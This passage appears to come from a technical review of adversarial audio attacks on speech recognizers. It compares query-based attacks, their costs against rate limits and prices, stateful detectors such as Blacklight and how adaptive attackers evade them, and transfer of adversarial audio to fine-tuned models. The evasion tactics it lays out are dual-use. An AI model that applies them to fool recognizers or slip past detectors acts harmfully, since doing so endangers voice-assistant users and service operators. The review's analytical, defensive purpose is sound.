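In Devil's Whisper (Chen, Yuan et al., 2020), the attacker uses most queries to collect training data. The attacker sends synthetic recordings of chosen commands to the service and trains a substitute model on the transcripts and confidence scores it returns. The substitute has to resemble the service only on those commands, which takes much less data than copying the whole recognizer. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to create adversarial audio and tests it on the service.

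Guo and colleagues estimate that Devil's Whisper needs 1,500 queries to train a substitute model covering ten commands, plus roughly 100 queries per command to test candidates, for a total of about 250 queries per command. Each training query was 25 seconds long, while PhantomSound's queries lasted one second. Devil's Whisper needed to send about 72 minutes of audio per example, compared with 5 minutes for PhantomSound's untargeted attack and 25 minutes for its targeted attack.

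Reported success rates for the attack differ. Guo and colleagues cite the original results as 10 out of 10 on Google, Microsoft and IBM and 4 out of 10 on Amazon. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack with different commands, it succeeded on 5 out of 10 on Google and 8 out of 10 on Microsoft. Three other services return no scores, so they had to leave out the step that uses scores, and the attack succeeded on 14 out of 30. The missing scores may explain part of the drop, but the services were also different.

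### The counts side by side

In the table, "transcript" means the attack needs no scores. The figures for Taori and colleagues' attack and Devil's Whisper come from Zheng and colleagues.

| Attack | Year | Output needed | Target | Queries per example | Success rate | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues, targeted | 2019 | logits | DeepSpeech | about 300,000 | 35% (10% when repeated) | 18.7 dB (when repeated) |
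| Devil's Whisper, targeted | 2020 | confidence scores, where available | Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek | about 1,500, mostly to train the substitute | 54% (when repeated) | 9.2 dB (when repeated) |
| Occam, targeted | 2021 | transcript | Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek | 30,000 (Google: 10,000) | 100% | 14.4 dB |
| Occam, untargeted | 2021 | transcript | the same five | 200 | 100% | 32.4 dB |
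| TAINT, targeted | 2022 | transcript | Google, through video calls | under 1,500 | close to 100% | 16.7 dB |
| PhantomSound, untargeted | 2023 | transcript | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM | 301 | 100% on DeepSpeech | other measure |
| PhantomSound, targeted | 2023 | transcript | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM | 1,229 to 1,997 | 68% | other measure |
| ALIF, sent as a file | 2024 | transcript | Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek, Tencent | about 35 per file, ten files per command | 95.8% (best settings) | does not apply |
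| ALIF, through a loudspeaker | 2024 | transcript | Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek, Tencent | 400 | 81.3% (best settings) | does not apply |

The clearest evidence that search methods have improved comes from comparing Occam and TAINT on Google's service. Both attacks used only transcripts. TAINT reached a slightly higher SNR with less than a sixth of the queries, even though its audio passed through a video call. The comparison is imperfect because the tests were a year apart and TAINT's original audio was also chosen to mask the perturbation.

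Smaller search spaces help because, as the cosine formula shows, each query gives more information about each number when there are fewer numbers to adjust. Occam gets part of this benefit by working on one group of samples at a time, PhantomSound by choosing among 453 speech clips, and ALIF by adjusting linguistic features.

An attack's starting point matters just as much. Taori and colleagues' attack started with a recording of something else and had to turn it into the target sentence, whereas Occam starts with the target sentence and uses its queries to hide it. PhantomSound starts with a command that differs from the target by only a word or so.

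The remaining way to save queries is to use other models. Text-to-speech programs and recognizers learn related things about how words sound, so an attacker can use a text-to-speech program to work out much of what would otherwise take queries, which is why ALIF can sometimes succeed with a single query. Devil's Whisper uses a substitute model for the same purpose. NI-Occam and ZQ-Attack rely entirely on other models and need no queries.

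Still, the fall from 300,000 queries to 35 overstates the progress, because the attacks differ in difficulty. Changing "right" to "left" is easier than hiding "open the door" in a song, and distorting a command is easier than either. Cheng and colleagues claim that ALIF saves 97.7% of the queries Devil's Whisper needs, comparing 35 with 1,500. But if one counts ten files per command for ALIF and divides the queries used to train Devil's Whisper's substitute model among ten commands, ALIF needs about 350 per command and Devil's Whisper about 250, so the saving disappears. For a targeted command hidden in other audio, the best-supported figure here is TAINT's, somewhat under 1,500 queries.

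An attacker can also play a finished file to every victim who uses the same recognizer, so the number of queries per use can be lower than the number per example. Guo and colleagues tested four of PhantomSound's perturbations, made from one man's voice, on 100 other speakers. The perturbations caused errors for 98% of the men and 74% of the women, but produced the chosen transcript much less often.

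### Changes in the services since these tests

An adversarial audio file can stop working when the company updates its recognizer. Cheng and colleagues made 50 to 100 working files for each service on 1 October 2022 and tried them again in January 2023. All of them still worked on Amazon, 94% on Tencent and 92% on Microsoft, but only 74% on iFlytek. Zheng and colleagues note that Devil's Whisper had already failed on updated versions of Siri. When an update stops a file from working, the attacker has to query the service again to make a new one.

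The commercial recognizers have changed further since these tests, so the table records what attackers could do to services of roughly 2020 to early 2023. A current recognizer might need more queries or fewer, and better recognition doesn't necessarily mean more. Cheng and colleagues added noise to ordinary speech and found Amazon's service among the most robust and Google's the least, yet they could attack Amazon easily and could not produce good adversarial files for Google. They suggest that a recognizer that copes well with distorted speech will also accept distorted commands. PhantomSound's results fit this pattern, since Google's service rejected unclear audio most readily and took the most queries, but Occam reached a higher SNR on Google than on Microsoft with a third of the queries. With so few services in each test, the pattern may be a coincidence.

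## Limiting and monitoring queries

A company that runs an online recognizer can easily charge for queries and cap them, since online services do both anyway. It can also compare new recordings with earlier ones and refuse those that look like steps in a search for adversarial audio. This is harder, and nearly all the research on it concerns images.

### Rate limits, prices and caps

A rate limit restricts how fast an account can send queries. Operators use rate limits mainly to protect their servers from overload, so the limits can be far too high to hinder an attacker. In 2019 Google's image recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*). A good targeted attack needs about 1,500 queries, which a speech service with the same limit would allow in 50 seconds.

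Price is not much of an obstacle either. If a service charges $0.02 per minute of audio (an assumed price) and each query lasts five seconds, 1,500 queries (125 minutes) cost $2.50 and 10,000 queries (833 minutes) cost about $17. The table covers other attack sizes and adds a hypothetical cap of 100 queries a day.

| Queries | Audio | Cost at $0.02 a minute | Time for one account at 100 queries a day |
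|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 minutes | $0.33 | 2 days |
| 350 | 29 minutes | $0.58 | 4 days |
| 1,500 | 125 minutes | $2.50 | 15 days |
| 10,000 | 833 minutes | $17 | 100 days |
| 30,000 | 2,500 minutes | $50 | 300 days |
| 300,000 | 25,000 minutes | $500 | 8 years |

Billing rules can affect the cost of an attack as much as the price does. If a service bills every request as at least 15 seconds, five-second queries cost three times as much, and the 1,500 queries come to $7.50. Free allowances lower the cost. If every new account comes with 60 free minutes, each account covers 720 five-second queries, so an attacker with three accounts could run the same attack for free.

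None of these sums would deter someone who expects to open a lock or make a bank transfer, especially since one file may work on many victims. Price matters more to an attacker who needs a new file every time. For example, garbling the transcripts of 1,000 different recordings, at 200 queries each, would cost about $333. Otherwise, price alone deters only attackers who use the very inefficient methods of around 2019.

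A hard cap is more effective because the attacker can't pay to get past it. Few households would send a voice assistant 100 commands a day, so the cap in the table would affect hardly anyone, but it would stretch a 1,500-query attack to 15 days. The company may also update the recognizer in that time and disrupt an unfinished search. But the most efficient attacks would still take only a few days, and because the cap applies to each account, an attacker with 15 accounts can send all 1,500 queries in one day. A transcription service also has business customers who send thousands of recordings a day, and an attacker can sign up as one of them.

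### Withholding the scores

An operator can also make each query less useful to an attacker by leaving out the confidence scores, but users then can't use low scores to find words to check by hand. A compromise is to round the scores, for example to the nearest 10%, so that a drop from 90% to 88% doesn't show. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) describe truncating scores or adding noise to them as an easy defence against attacks that rely on them.

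Attackers who don't receive scores can use methods that need only the label, though these may take more queries. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on image classifiers. One attack took a median of 1,961 queries on small colour images when it received scores, and 6,447 when it received only the label. On larger images it took 10,213 with scores, while the label-only version usually hadn't finished after 100,000. But a different label-only attack with a better search method took 957 queries on the small images and 12,625 on the larger ones. The attacks measure the size of a perturbation differently, so the comparison is rough.

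The little evidence from speech recognition is consistent with this. Withholding scores may have made Devil's Whisper less effective, but it made almost no difference to short untargeted attacks on DeepSpeech.

### Stateful detection step by step

Caps and prices apply to every query alike, whereas stateful detection tries to pick out the suspicious ones. An attacker refining a perturbation sends hundreds of near-copies of one recording, while ordinary users mostly send largely unrelated recordings. The operator can therefore store past queries and flag new ones that are too similar to them.

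Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues designed for image classifiers, does this in four steps.

1. **Fingerprint the query.** A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Blacklight first rounds them coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear. It then takes every run of 20 consecutive numbers, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs, and converts each run into a hash. A hash is a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input. The fingerprint consists of the top 50 hashes in numerical order.
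2. **Compare it with the store.** Blacklight looks up the 50 hashes in a table of earlier fingerprints and finds the one with the most hashes in common. This takes a few milliseconds with 100,000 fingerprints in the store.
3. **Apply a threshold.** If the two fingerprints share more than 25 of their 50 hashes, Blacklight flags the query.
4. **Reject the query.** The sender gets no label back, and so learns nothing about the classifier from that query.

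Changing one number in the image affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so a near-copy usually keeps most of its fingerprint. The attacker can't work out which parts of the image the fingerprint came from, because Blacklight mixes a secret random value into every hash.

The chance of flagging a query depends on how many hashes the attacker has changed. Let N be the number of hashes per image and D the number that differ between two images. Li, Shan and colleagues prove that

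P(flag) ≤ Σ (over k = 26 … 50) C(N − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The right-hand side is the chance of drawing more than 25 unchanged hashes in a random draw of 50. If a tenth of the hashes have changed, the draw contains about 45 unchanged ones and almost always passes the threshold. If 60% have changed, it contains about 20 on average, and the chance of passing the threshold is about 6%. The rates that the researchers measured were close to this bound.

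### One store per account, or one for everyone

Chen, Carlini and Wagner's earlier detector keeps a separate store of queries for each account. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, which are similar for images that look alike. The detector then computes the average distance between a new query and its 50 nearest neighbours in the store. If the distance is too small, the operator bans the account, and the attacker has to open another one.

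An attacker needs a new account after each detection, so the difficulty of an attack depends on how many detections it triggers. Two standard attacks triggered averages of 288 and 6,377 detections before they produced a single adversarial image. The researchers then disguised the queries, for example by changing the brightness. Their best disguise, which used a neural network to alter each query, still led to 97 detections.

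Chen, Carlini and Wagner also worked out what it would take to avoid every ban with a single account, if the attacker somehow knew when the next detection was coming. If the store keeps queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait for it to empty 97 times, which takes over a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push the old ones out with unrelated images. This takes about 970,000 queries, which would cost roughly $1,500 at Google's 2019 price for image recognition, compared with $20 without the detector. A detector can therefore make query fees matter even when they are too low to deter attackers on their own.

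All of this depends on accounts being hard to get. Li, Shan and colleagues assume that they are easy to get, and that an attacker who loses one continues with another. Under that assumption, the per-account detector flagged under 2% of the attack's queries because it starts again with an empty store after each detection, and between 78% and 100% of persistent attacks succeeded.

Blacklight keeps the fingerprints of all users' queries in one store, so spreading an attack over many accounts doesn't help. The fingerprints of a million images take up about 2 GB. Blacklight rejects single queries instead of banning accounts, so an innocent user loses only one answer to a false alarm.

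The global store has to be emptied from time to time, for instance once a day, and a patient attacker can wait for each reset. When Li, Shan and colleagues simulated this, the fastest attack got roughly one useful answer a day and needed 1,092 resets, or about three years. But at that rate, an attack that needs only 35 queries would take five weeks.

A global store of speech queries also keeps a trace of everyone's recordings. Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out that storing queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Storing hashes reduces this risk because the original recordings are hard to recover from them.

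### How well it works

In its original tests, Blacklight detected every run of five attacks on four image classification tasks. It detected four of the attacks after an average of two to seven queries and flagged at least 95% of their queries. The fifth attack starts from an unrelated image and moves slowly, so detection took 19 to 48 queries. When Blacklight rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false alarm rate stayed below 0.1%.

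To simulate more efficient attacks, which would send fewer queries, the researchers kept only a sample of each attack's queries. With 50 queries left, Blacklight still detected between 89% and 100% of attacks. With ten left, the rate ranged from 31% to 100%, depending on the attack.

These results did not hold against attackers who adapted to the defence. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested four defences, including Blacklight and the detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner. Each rejected query or banned account reveals something about how similar queries must be to trigger the defence, and an attacker can use this to stay just below the threshold. Adapting the attacks in this way raised the best success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% on several sets of images. Li, Shan and colleagues had found Blacklight robust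 to adaptive attackers, including some who knew every setting except the secret random value, but those attackers were evidently too weak to test it properly.

A stricter threshold can detect more attacks, but it also produces more false alarms. Li, Shan and colleagues tested this against attackers who allowed themselves four times the usual perturbation. With a threshold of 25 shared hashes, Blacklight detected only 40% of runs of the two attacks that were hardest for it to detect. Lowering the threshold to 15 raised detection to 95% for one of these attacks but left it at 40% for the other, and the false alarm rate rose to 0.74%. For a service with a million customer queries a day, that means 7,400 are wrongly rejected.

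Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the attacker adds random noise δ to a query. Their result is equivalent to

detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ K · M / (1 − false alarm rate) )

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the noise and M is the average distance between two harmless queries. K measures how unevenly the fingerprint reflects real distances, and equals 1 if it reflects them perfectly. The right-hand side gets smaller if the false alarm rate is lower or if the noise spreads the attacker's queries further apart.

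The bound is loose, because it has little effect until the attacker's queries are about as far apart as unrelated ones. In experiments, the trade-off appeared at much smaller distances. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar defence, PIHA, on up to a million images, and at every threshold a higher detection rate came with more false alarms.

### Repairs since 2023

Two later defences try to avoid the trade-off by using more than the similarity between two queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one, gradually building a graph. An attacker typically sends a cluster of queries around one point, then moves to a new point and sends another cluster, so the graph grows like a tree. Harmless queries don't form this pattern. A statistical check first removes most harmless queries, and a neural network then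 classifies the graph by its shape.

With this defence in place, Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded 4.08% of the time, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The false alarm rate was 0.04%. But they designed the attack to beat defences that compare individual queries, so an attacker who disguises the shape of the graph might do better.

Lee, Fang and Chang's 2026 defence uses the classifier's scores as well as the similarity between queries. In an attack, each query builds on the result of the last one, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. The defence first groups similar queries, using a loose threshold, and then runs a statistical test for drift on each group's scores. The operator can run this test even if users never see the scores.

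The test traffic included 2,000 harmless surveillance camera stills that look very much alike. Blacklight flagged many of them, and its overall false alarm rate was 31% on one set of images and 42% on the other. Retuning Blacklight removed the false alarms but cut average detection to 67% and 54%. The new defence detected an average of 100% of attack queries, to the nearest percent, with false alarm rates of 0% and 6%.

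Lee and colleagues report that their defence also withstands Feng and colleagues' attack. The defence needs at least 15 similar queries before it can run the test, and it took 20 to 45 queries on average to identify an attack. That is fast enough to stop an attack that needs thousands of queries, but an attack on speech that needs 35 per file could finish before it is detected.

### The one test on audio

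All the results so far come from images, and Li, Shan and colleagues left speech to future work. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks*, adapted the idea to sound. Their detector fingerprints each recording much as music recognition apps do, by finding the strongest peaks in the spectrogram and noting their frequencies and times. A little noise barely moves these peaks. The detector compares each new recording with the last 75 and raises an alarm if the weighted average similarity is above a threshold.

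The researchers tested four attacks and counted how many blocks of 75 queries the detector flagged. CommanderSong, for example, took about 300 queries, or four blocks, of which the detector flagged 3.92 on average.

| Attack | Type | Detection rate | With half the queries unrelated | With 60% unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | white-box | 98% | 76% | 5% |
| Devil's Whisper | black-box | 85% | 33% | 0% |
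| Qin and colleagues' masking attack | white-box | 84% | 84% | 3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | white-box | 82.5% | 80% | 0% |

Three of these attacks are white-box, so their "queries" are gradient steps. A real attacker would run them on a private computer, where the operator would never see them. Only the Devil's Whisper result provides much evidence about protecting an online service. Even for that attack, Guo, Sun and colleagues count about 150 queries, which is a tenth of the total when the queries used to train the substitute model are included.

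The abstract gives an average detection rate of over 90%, but the detector reaches this only when the researchers add a little noise to the recordings. The noise fills the silent gaps in speech, leaving more sound to fingerprint. It raised detection of the two attacks on spoken recordings but made no difference for Devil's Whisper, which hides its commands in music.

The last two columns of the table show a more serious weakness. The detector averages over all 75 stored recordings, so unrelated ones pull the score down, and when 60% of the queries are unrelated filler, it almost stops working. The researchers argue that sending so many extra queries would dramatically raise the attacker's costs, but the total is only 2.5 times as large. At the assumed price, a 1,500-query attack would cost $6.25 instead of $2.50.

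Blacklight is much less sensitive to filler because it looks for the single best match in the store. Averaging also rules out using one store of this size for all accounts, because on a busy service other people's recordings would fill the 75 places and hide the attack. The detector therefore has to work per account, but the attacker can spread the queries over several accounts.

### Why speech is harder to monitor

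Many people give a voice assistant the same few commands. Recordings of "turn on the lights" differ in voice, room and timing, but they are much closer to each other than random photographs are. This makes M smaller in Hooda and colleagues' bound, so the attacker needs less noise to blend in. Guo, Sun and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of a collection of music clips and read speech. They did not test it on many users speaking the same command, so the false alarm rate for a voice assistant is unknown.

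Some harmless recordings are identical. Thousands of business calls open with recorded greetings, and one television advert can activate assistants in many homes at once. A global store would flag every copy after the first unless the operator kept a list of known recordings to ignore.

The hardest case for a similarity detector is probably a user whom the recognizer has misheard. That person will say "call mom" again, and perhaps a third time, within a few seconds and in the same voice and room. These repeats closely resemble the start of an attack, and if the detector rejects them, it blocks a user who is only trying to correct the recognizer's mistake. Lee and colleagues' test for drift might help, since three attempts are too few to trigger it, but nobody seems to have tried it on speech.

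Pauses in speech would presumably make unrelated recordings match, because silent stretches would all produce the same hashes. Blacklight had to use longer runs of numbers for pictures of handwritten digits because their large black backgrounds caused the same problem. Fingerprints based on spectrogram peaks avoid the problem, but speech has fewer peaks than music.

Attacks that train a substitute model can also be hard to detect, because the training recordings don't have to resemble each other. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested such an attack on images, using training queries that were deliberately far apart. It triggered 82 detections, fewer than any other attack they tested, but it succeeded only 14% of the time and only without a chosen target. In speech recognition, the substitute model for Devil's Whisper learns from recordings of several different commands, which an operator could easily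 mistake for an ordinary app's traffic.

### Devices the attacker owns

An attacker doesn't need an online account if the same recognizer runs on a phone or a smart speaker. They can buy the device, put it in a quiet room and play sounds to it all day. At ten seconds per attempt, 1,500 queries take about four hours and 10,000 take a little over a day.

The company's ability to limit and monitor queries depends on where the recognition happens. If the speaker sends its audio to the company's servers, the company can still count and compare queries, and it can cap them per device. If the recognizer works offline, the queries stay on the device, so the company cannot log them, charge for them or collect them in a central store. The manufacturer could build a cap into the device, but it would also lock out owners who have to repeat themselves, and an attacker with several devices could switch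 to another after reaching the cap.

When the speech recognition model runs on a device, an attacker can query it as a black box without limit and doesn't need to extract its weights. Audio that fools one device should also fool other people's devices of the same kind, even if it fails against the company's online service.

### Attacks that send no queries

Even a perfect detector with a global store of past recordings, and no attacker-owned devices to account for, would detect only attackers who develop their audio by querying the target. If an attacker does all the work on a substitute model, the first recording to reach the service is the finished adversarial audio. The store has no earlier versions to match it against, and submitting it once costs a fraction of a cent and stays under any query cap.

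Chen, Carlini and Wagner state that their detector by definition can't detect attacks that make no queries, and Li, Shan and colleagues say the same of Blacklight. Both groups therefore suggest combining detection with adversarial training. The success of an attack without queries depends on how often audio made to fool one recognizer also fools another.

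## When adversarial audio carries over from one recognizer to another

Adversarial audio made on one recognizer sometimes fools another, because the two models may react to the same small changes in sound. In published tests, the share of files that carried over ranged from none to nearly all. It depends heavily on how closely related the models are and on whether the attacker wants the second recognizer to output a particular sentence or just to make errors.

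### The gradient argument

Call the attacker's substitute model A and the hidden target B, and write g_A and g_B for the gradients of their losses at the recording x. For a small perturbation δ, B's loss changes almost in a straight line:

L_B(x + δ, y) ≈ L_B(x, y) + g_B · δ

The dot product g_B · δ multiplies the two lists of numbers sample by sample and adds up the results. The attacker can see only A. If ε limits the total size of the perturbation, the attacker raises A's loss most by pointing δ along g_A, so that δ = ε · g_A / ‖g_A‖. The same perturbation then affects B as follows:

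rise in B's loss ≈ ε · ‖g_B‖ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the perturbation works as well as one made on B itself. If they are at right angles, the perturbation has no effect on B. *TransferBreaker* uses this argument to explain why attacks on a public model also work on private models made from it.

Even weak alignment helps an attacker. In a five-second recording of 80,000 samples, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0035, so a cosine of 0.1 is nearly 30 times larger. At 0.1, a perturbation made on A raises B's loss as much as one made on B at a tenth of the amplitude (20 dB quieter). An attacker who can tolerate a louder perturbation can make up much of the difference.

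The straight line is only an approximation. Real attacks take tens to thousands of steps, and the later ones may exploit details of A that B doesn't share. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, summarise work by Demontis and colleagues, who found that transfer depends on the size of the target's gradient, its alignment with the substitute's gradient, and how much the loss varies around the points where the attack is working. The formula includes size and alignment but not this variation.

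In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) attacked a substitute model with and without dropout, which disables a random part of the network at each step. The attack succeeded faster on the substitute without dropout, but it carried over to other models only with dropout. Dropout presumably helps because the perturbation can't depend on any one part of the network.

### Why a chosen sentence carries over less often than an error

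An untargeted attacker doesn't care which words recognizer B gets wrong, so even a perturbation that aligns poorly with B's gradient may cause enough errors to succeed.

A targeted attack has to get every word right. If each word of a five-word command transfers to another recognizer 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole command transfers about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 50% per word, that falls to about 3%.

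Olivier and colleagues tested this by varying how specific the target was. They first attacked a ten-class image classifier, dictating its k most likely answers in order instead of just the top one. The attack's success rate on that classifier stayed above 95% as k increased, but on another classifier it fell from over 30% for one answer to nearly 10%, the level of chance. A sentence is a far more specific target than a few image labels, since there are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words.

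They then tried an easier target for speech. They trained five small recognizers and tried only to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. Averaged over all 20 pairs of models, 18% of these attacks carried over. The figure for whole sentences is 0%, but it comes from Abdullah and colleagues' experiments on DeepSpeech 2, so the models differed as well as the targets.

### The dispute over transfer in speech

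The dispute began when Abdullah and colleagues made more than 17,000 adversarial files on one DeepSpeech model and tried them on nine others. According to Chen and colleagues, none of the files worked on any of the nine. Targeted attacks failed even between copies trained with the same settings, though accounts differ on whether the copies also started from the same random weights. In a 2022 follow-up, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah and colleagues looked for the causes. As Olivier and colleagues summarise it, the obstacles to transfer included recurrent networks, a large number of possible outputs, and MFCCs, a compressed description of the spectrum that many older recognizers use as input.

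In 2021, Chen and colleagues argued that the files had failed because their hidden phrases were too weak, and that nothing about speech recognition rules out transfer. They used the same kind of gradient attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0, but added a noise model and a frequency filter to make the perturbation sturdier. They hid each of ten phrases in a two-second song clip, ran 1,500 steps, and saved a file every ten steps. Five of the ten phrases carried over to Microsoft's commercial service, as the table shows.

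| Hidden phrase | Files that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Of these, on DeepSpeech 0.3.0 | Of these, on Microsoft's service | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 | 4.9 to 12.2 dB |
| how is the weather | 78 | 12 | 75 | 5.1 to 6.2 dB |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 | 5.3 to 8.5 dB |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 | 3.9 to 7.3 dB |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 | 4.9 to 9.3 dB |

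For the other five phrases, the output contained only fragments, such as "bluetooth" for "connect bluetooth". The researchers had more success with an attack on Kaldi, an older open recognizer. Files with "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house" fooled both Google's and Microsoft's services.

This shows that targeted transfer is possible, but the test favoured the attacker. A file counted as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere among Microsoft's five most likely transcripts or DeepSpeech's ten. The files for each phrase were saved at different steps of a single run, so the sample is closer to ten phrases than to hundreds of independent files. The perturbations were also loud, with between 1/16 and 2/5 of the power of the song.

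It is also odd that "Turn off the light" nearly always worked on Microsoft's service but never on the later version of DeepSpeech, which is presumably more similar to the attacked model. At this volume, the perturbation may contain enough of the sound of the phrase for a good recognizer to pick it out. The attack would then carry over without the two models' gradients having to align.

### Transfer among self-supervised models

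Olivier and colleagues, who included Abdullah, found strong targeted transfer with much fainter perturbations. They studied recognizers such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which developers first train on unlabelled speech. In this self-supervised stage, the network learns to predict hidden parts of a recording from the rest. The developers then fine-tune it on transcribed speech.

The researchers took 85 recordings of read English, each three to seven seconds long, and gave each a target sentence of similar length. They adjusted the perturbation over 10,000 steps to lower the combined loss of two substitute models, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large. To avoid fitting it too closely to those two models, they kept the version with the lowest loss on a third, Data2Vec Base. The average SNR was 30 dB, so the perturbation had about 1/1,000 of the power of the speech.

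They then played the same files to twelve other recognizers. The table's "match with the target" is 100% minus the WER measured against the target sentence. A match of 80% means roughly four words in five matched the target, but it doesn't show how many files produced the whole sentence. The last column is the usual WER against the correct transcript, capped at 100%.

| Recognizer | Self-supervised training data | Match with the target | WER, capped |
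|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | audiobooks | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Large | audiobooks | 66.0% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (three versions) | audiobooks | 50.7% to 55.7% | 100% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | audiobooks | 50.4% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | audiobooks and other speech | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice (volunteers' recordings) | 19.7% | 100% |
| M-CTC Large | none | 7.5% | 76.4% |
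| Speech2Text | none | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | none | 5.9% | 86.4% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | none | 6.5% | 90.6% |

The last four rows show that errors carry over much more easily than a chosen sentence. These recognizers produced almost none of the target sentence, yet the same files ruined their transcripts. A recognizer that withstands transferred commands may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who only wants to garble its output.

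To check that self-supervised training was responsible, the researchers compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without it. They measured success by characters instead of words and counted anything above 20% as partial success. Attacks made on one self-supervised model had success rates of 25% to 47% on others trained from a different base, but only 7% to 11% on models without self-supervised training. Attacks made on models without that training reached at most about 4% on self-supervised ones.

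Lower accuracy doesn't explain the different result for the models without self-supervised training. Those models were less accurate, with WERs of 9.1% and 11.3% on clean speech, so the researchers also tested a self-supervised model with a WER of 11.1%, fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech. Attacks made on the larger self-supervised models still reached about 43% on it.

The researchers suggest that this is because there are many ways to transcribe speech. The same information appears at several frequencies, and a recognizer can learn to rely on only some of the cues. Two recognizers may therefore rely on different cues, even if they have the same design. Predicting hidden parts of the sound requires much more of the available information, so self-supervised models should share more cues. In the formula, shared cues would bring the gradients closer together. The researchers regard this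 as a hypothesis and did not measure how much the models' cues overlap.

### What reconciles the results

The three groups tested different things. Abdullah and colleagues tried to make older recurrent models output whole sentences, using attacks tuned closely to one model. Chen and colleagues used sturdier and much louder perturbations, and counted an attack as successful even if the phrase was only the recognizer's fifth or tenth choice. Olivier and colleagues used two substitute models at once to attack related modern models, and gave partial credit for each correct word.

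Transfer depended on both the models and the attack method. Dropout made attacks carry over between self-supervised models, but Olivier and colleagues report that it didn't help with ordinary ones. The results for "But" show that some targeted transfer is possible without self-supervised training if the target is easy enough. None of the three studies shows that a low-volume attack can reliably make an unrelated recognizer output the exact sentence an attacker chooses, whatever that sentence is.

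The table did not include Whisper. Xie and colleagues' perturbations carried over from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT but hardly to Whisper-small, which fits the idea that transfer works best within a model family. However, a generator produced those perturbations, and 10,000 steps of optimisation on each recording might have done more damage.

### Private models built on public ones

Two recognizers are most closely related when one is a private model fine-tuned from the other, a public base model. When fine-tuning starts, the two models are identical, so their gradients are too, and cos θ is 1. Training then moves the models apart, but they can end up much closer than two models trained separately. How far apart they end up determines whether the private model is safe from adversarial audio made using the public one.

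Olivier and colleagues found an early hint of this. They left attacks between models with the same base out of their transfer results because they did not regard them as real transfers, but they still reported the numbers. Three recognizers used the same wav2vec 2.0 base, fine-tuned on 1, 10 or 960 hours of speech. Targeted attacks made on one of them had character-level success rates of 43% to 81% on the others.

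In October 2026 *TransferBreaker* tested the relationship on a larger scale. The researchers fine-tuned four public models on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic speech. They then attacked the public versions with 50 gradient steps per recording, without querying the fine-tuned ones, and ran the altered recordings through the fine-tuned versions. The perturbations had an SNR of 27 dB and might be audible as a faint hiss in the pauses between words.

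| Fine-tuned model | Polish, WER clean → attacked | Portuguese, WER clean → attacked | Arabic, WER clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 9.6% → 86.7% | 12.5% → 83.6% | 24.7% → 110.0% |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 9.6% → 68.4% | 12.6% → 75.8% | 24.9% → 106.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large (XLSR) | 12.2% → 86.2% | 19.8% → 109.9% | 22.9% → 105.1% |
| MMS-1B | 8.9% → 84.0% | 14.2% → 97.9% | 24.7% → 97.3% |

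On average, the attack raised WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. The share of wrong characters rose from 4.3% to 48.3%, so some of the wrong words were partly correct, but few of these transcripts would be usable. The same files caused an average WER of 136% on the public models, so fine-tuning reduced the damage but did not come close to preventing it.

The direction of the perturbation caused the errors, since ordinary noise did far less harm. When the researchers mixed the Polish test recordings with background chatter at 15 dB, about 16 times as powerful as the perturbation, the WER of the fine-tuned Whisper-medium rose from 9.6% to only 12.9%. The attack raised it to 86.7%.

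The errors also depend on the type of model. Recognizers with CTC output, such as wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, tend to break words into misspelt fragments, which a reader would notice. Whisper can produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late became a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. If the invented text suited the context better, a reader might not notice the error.

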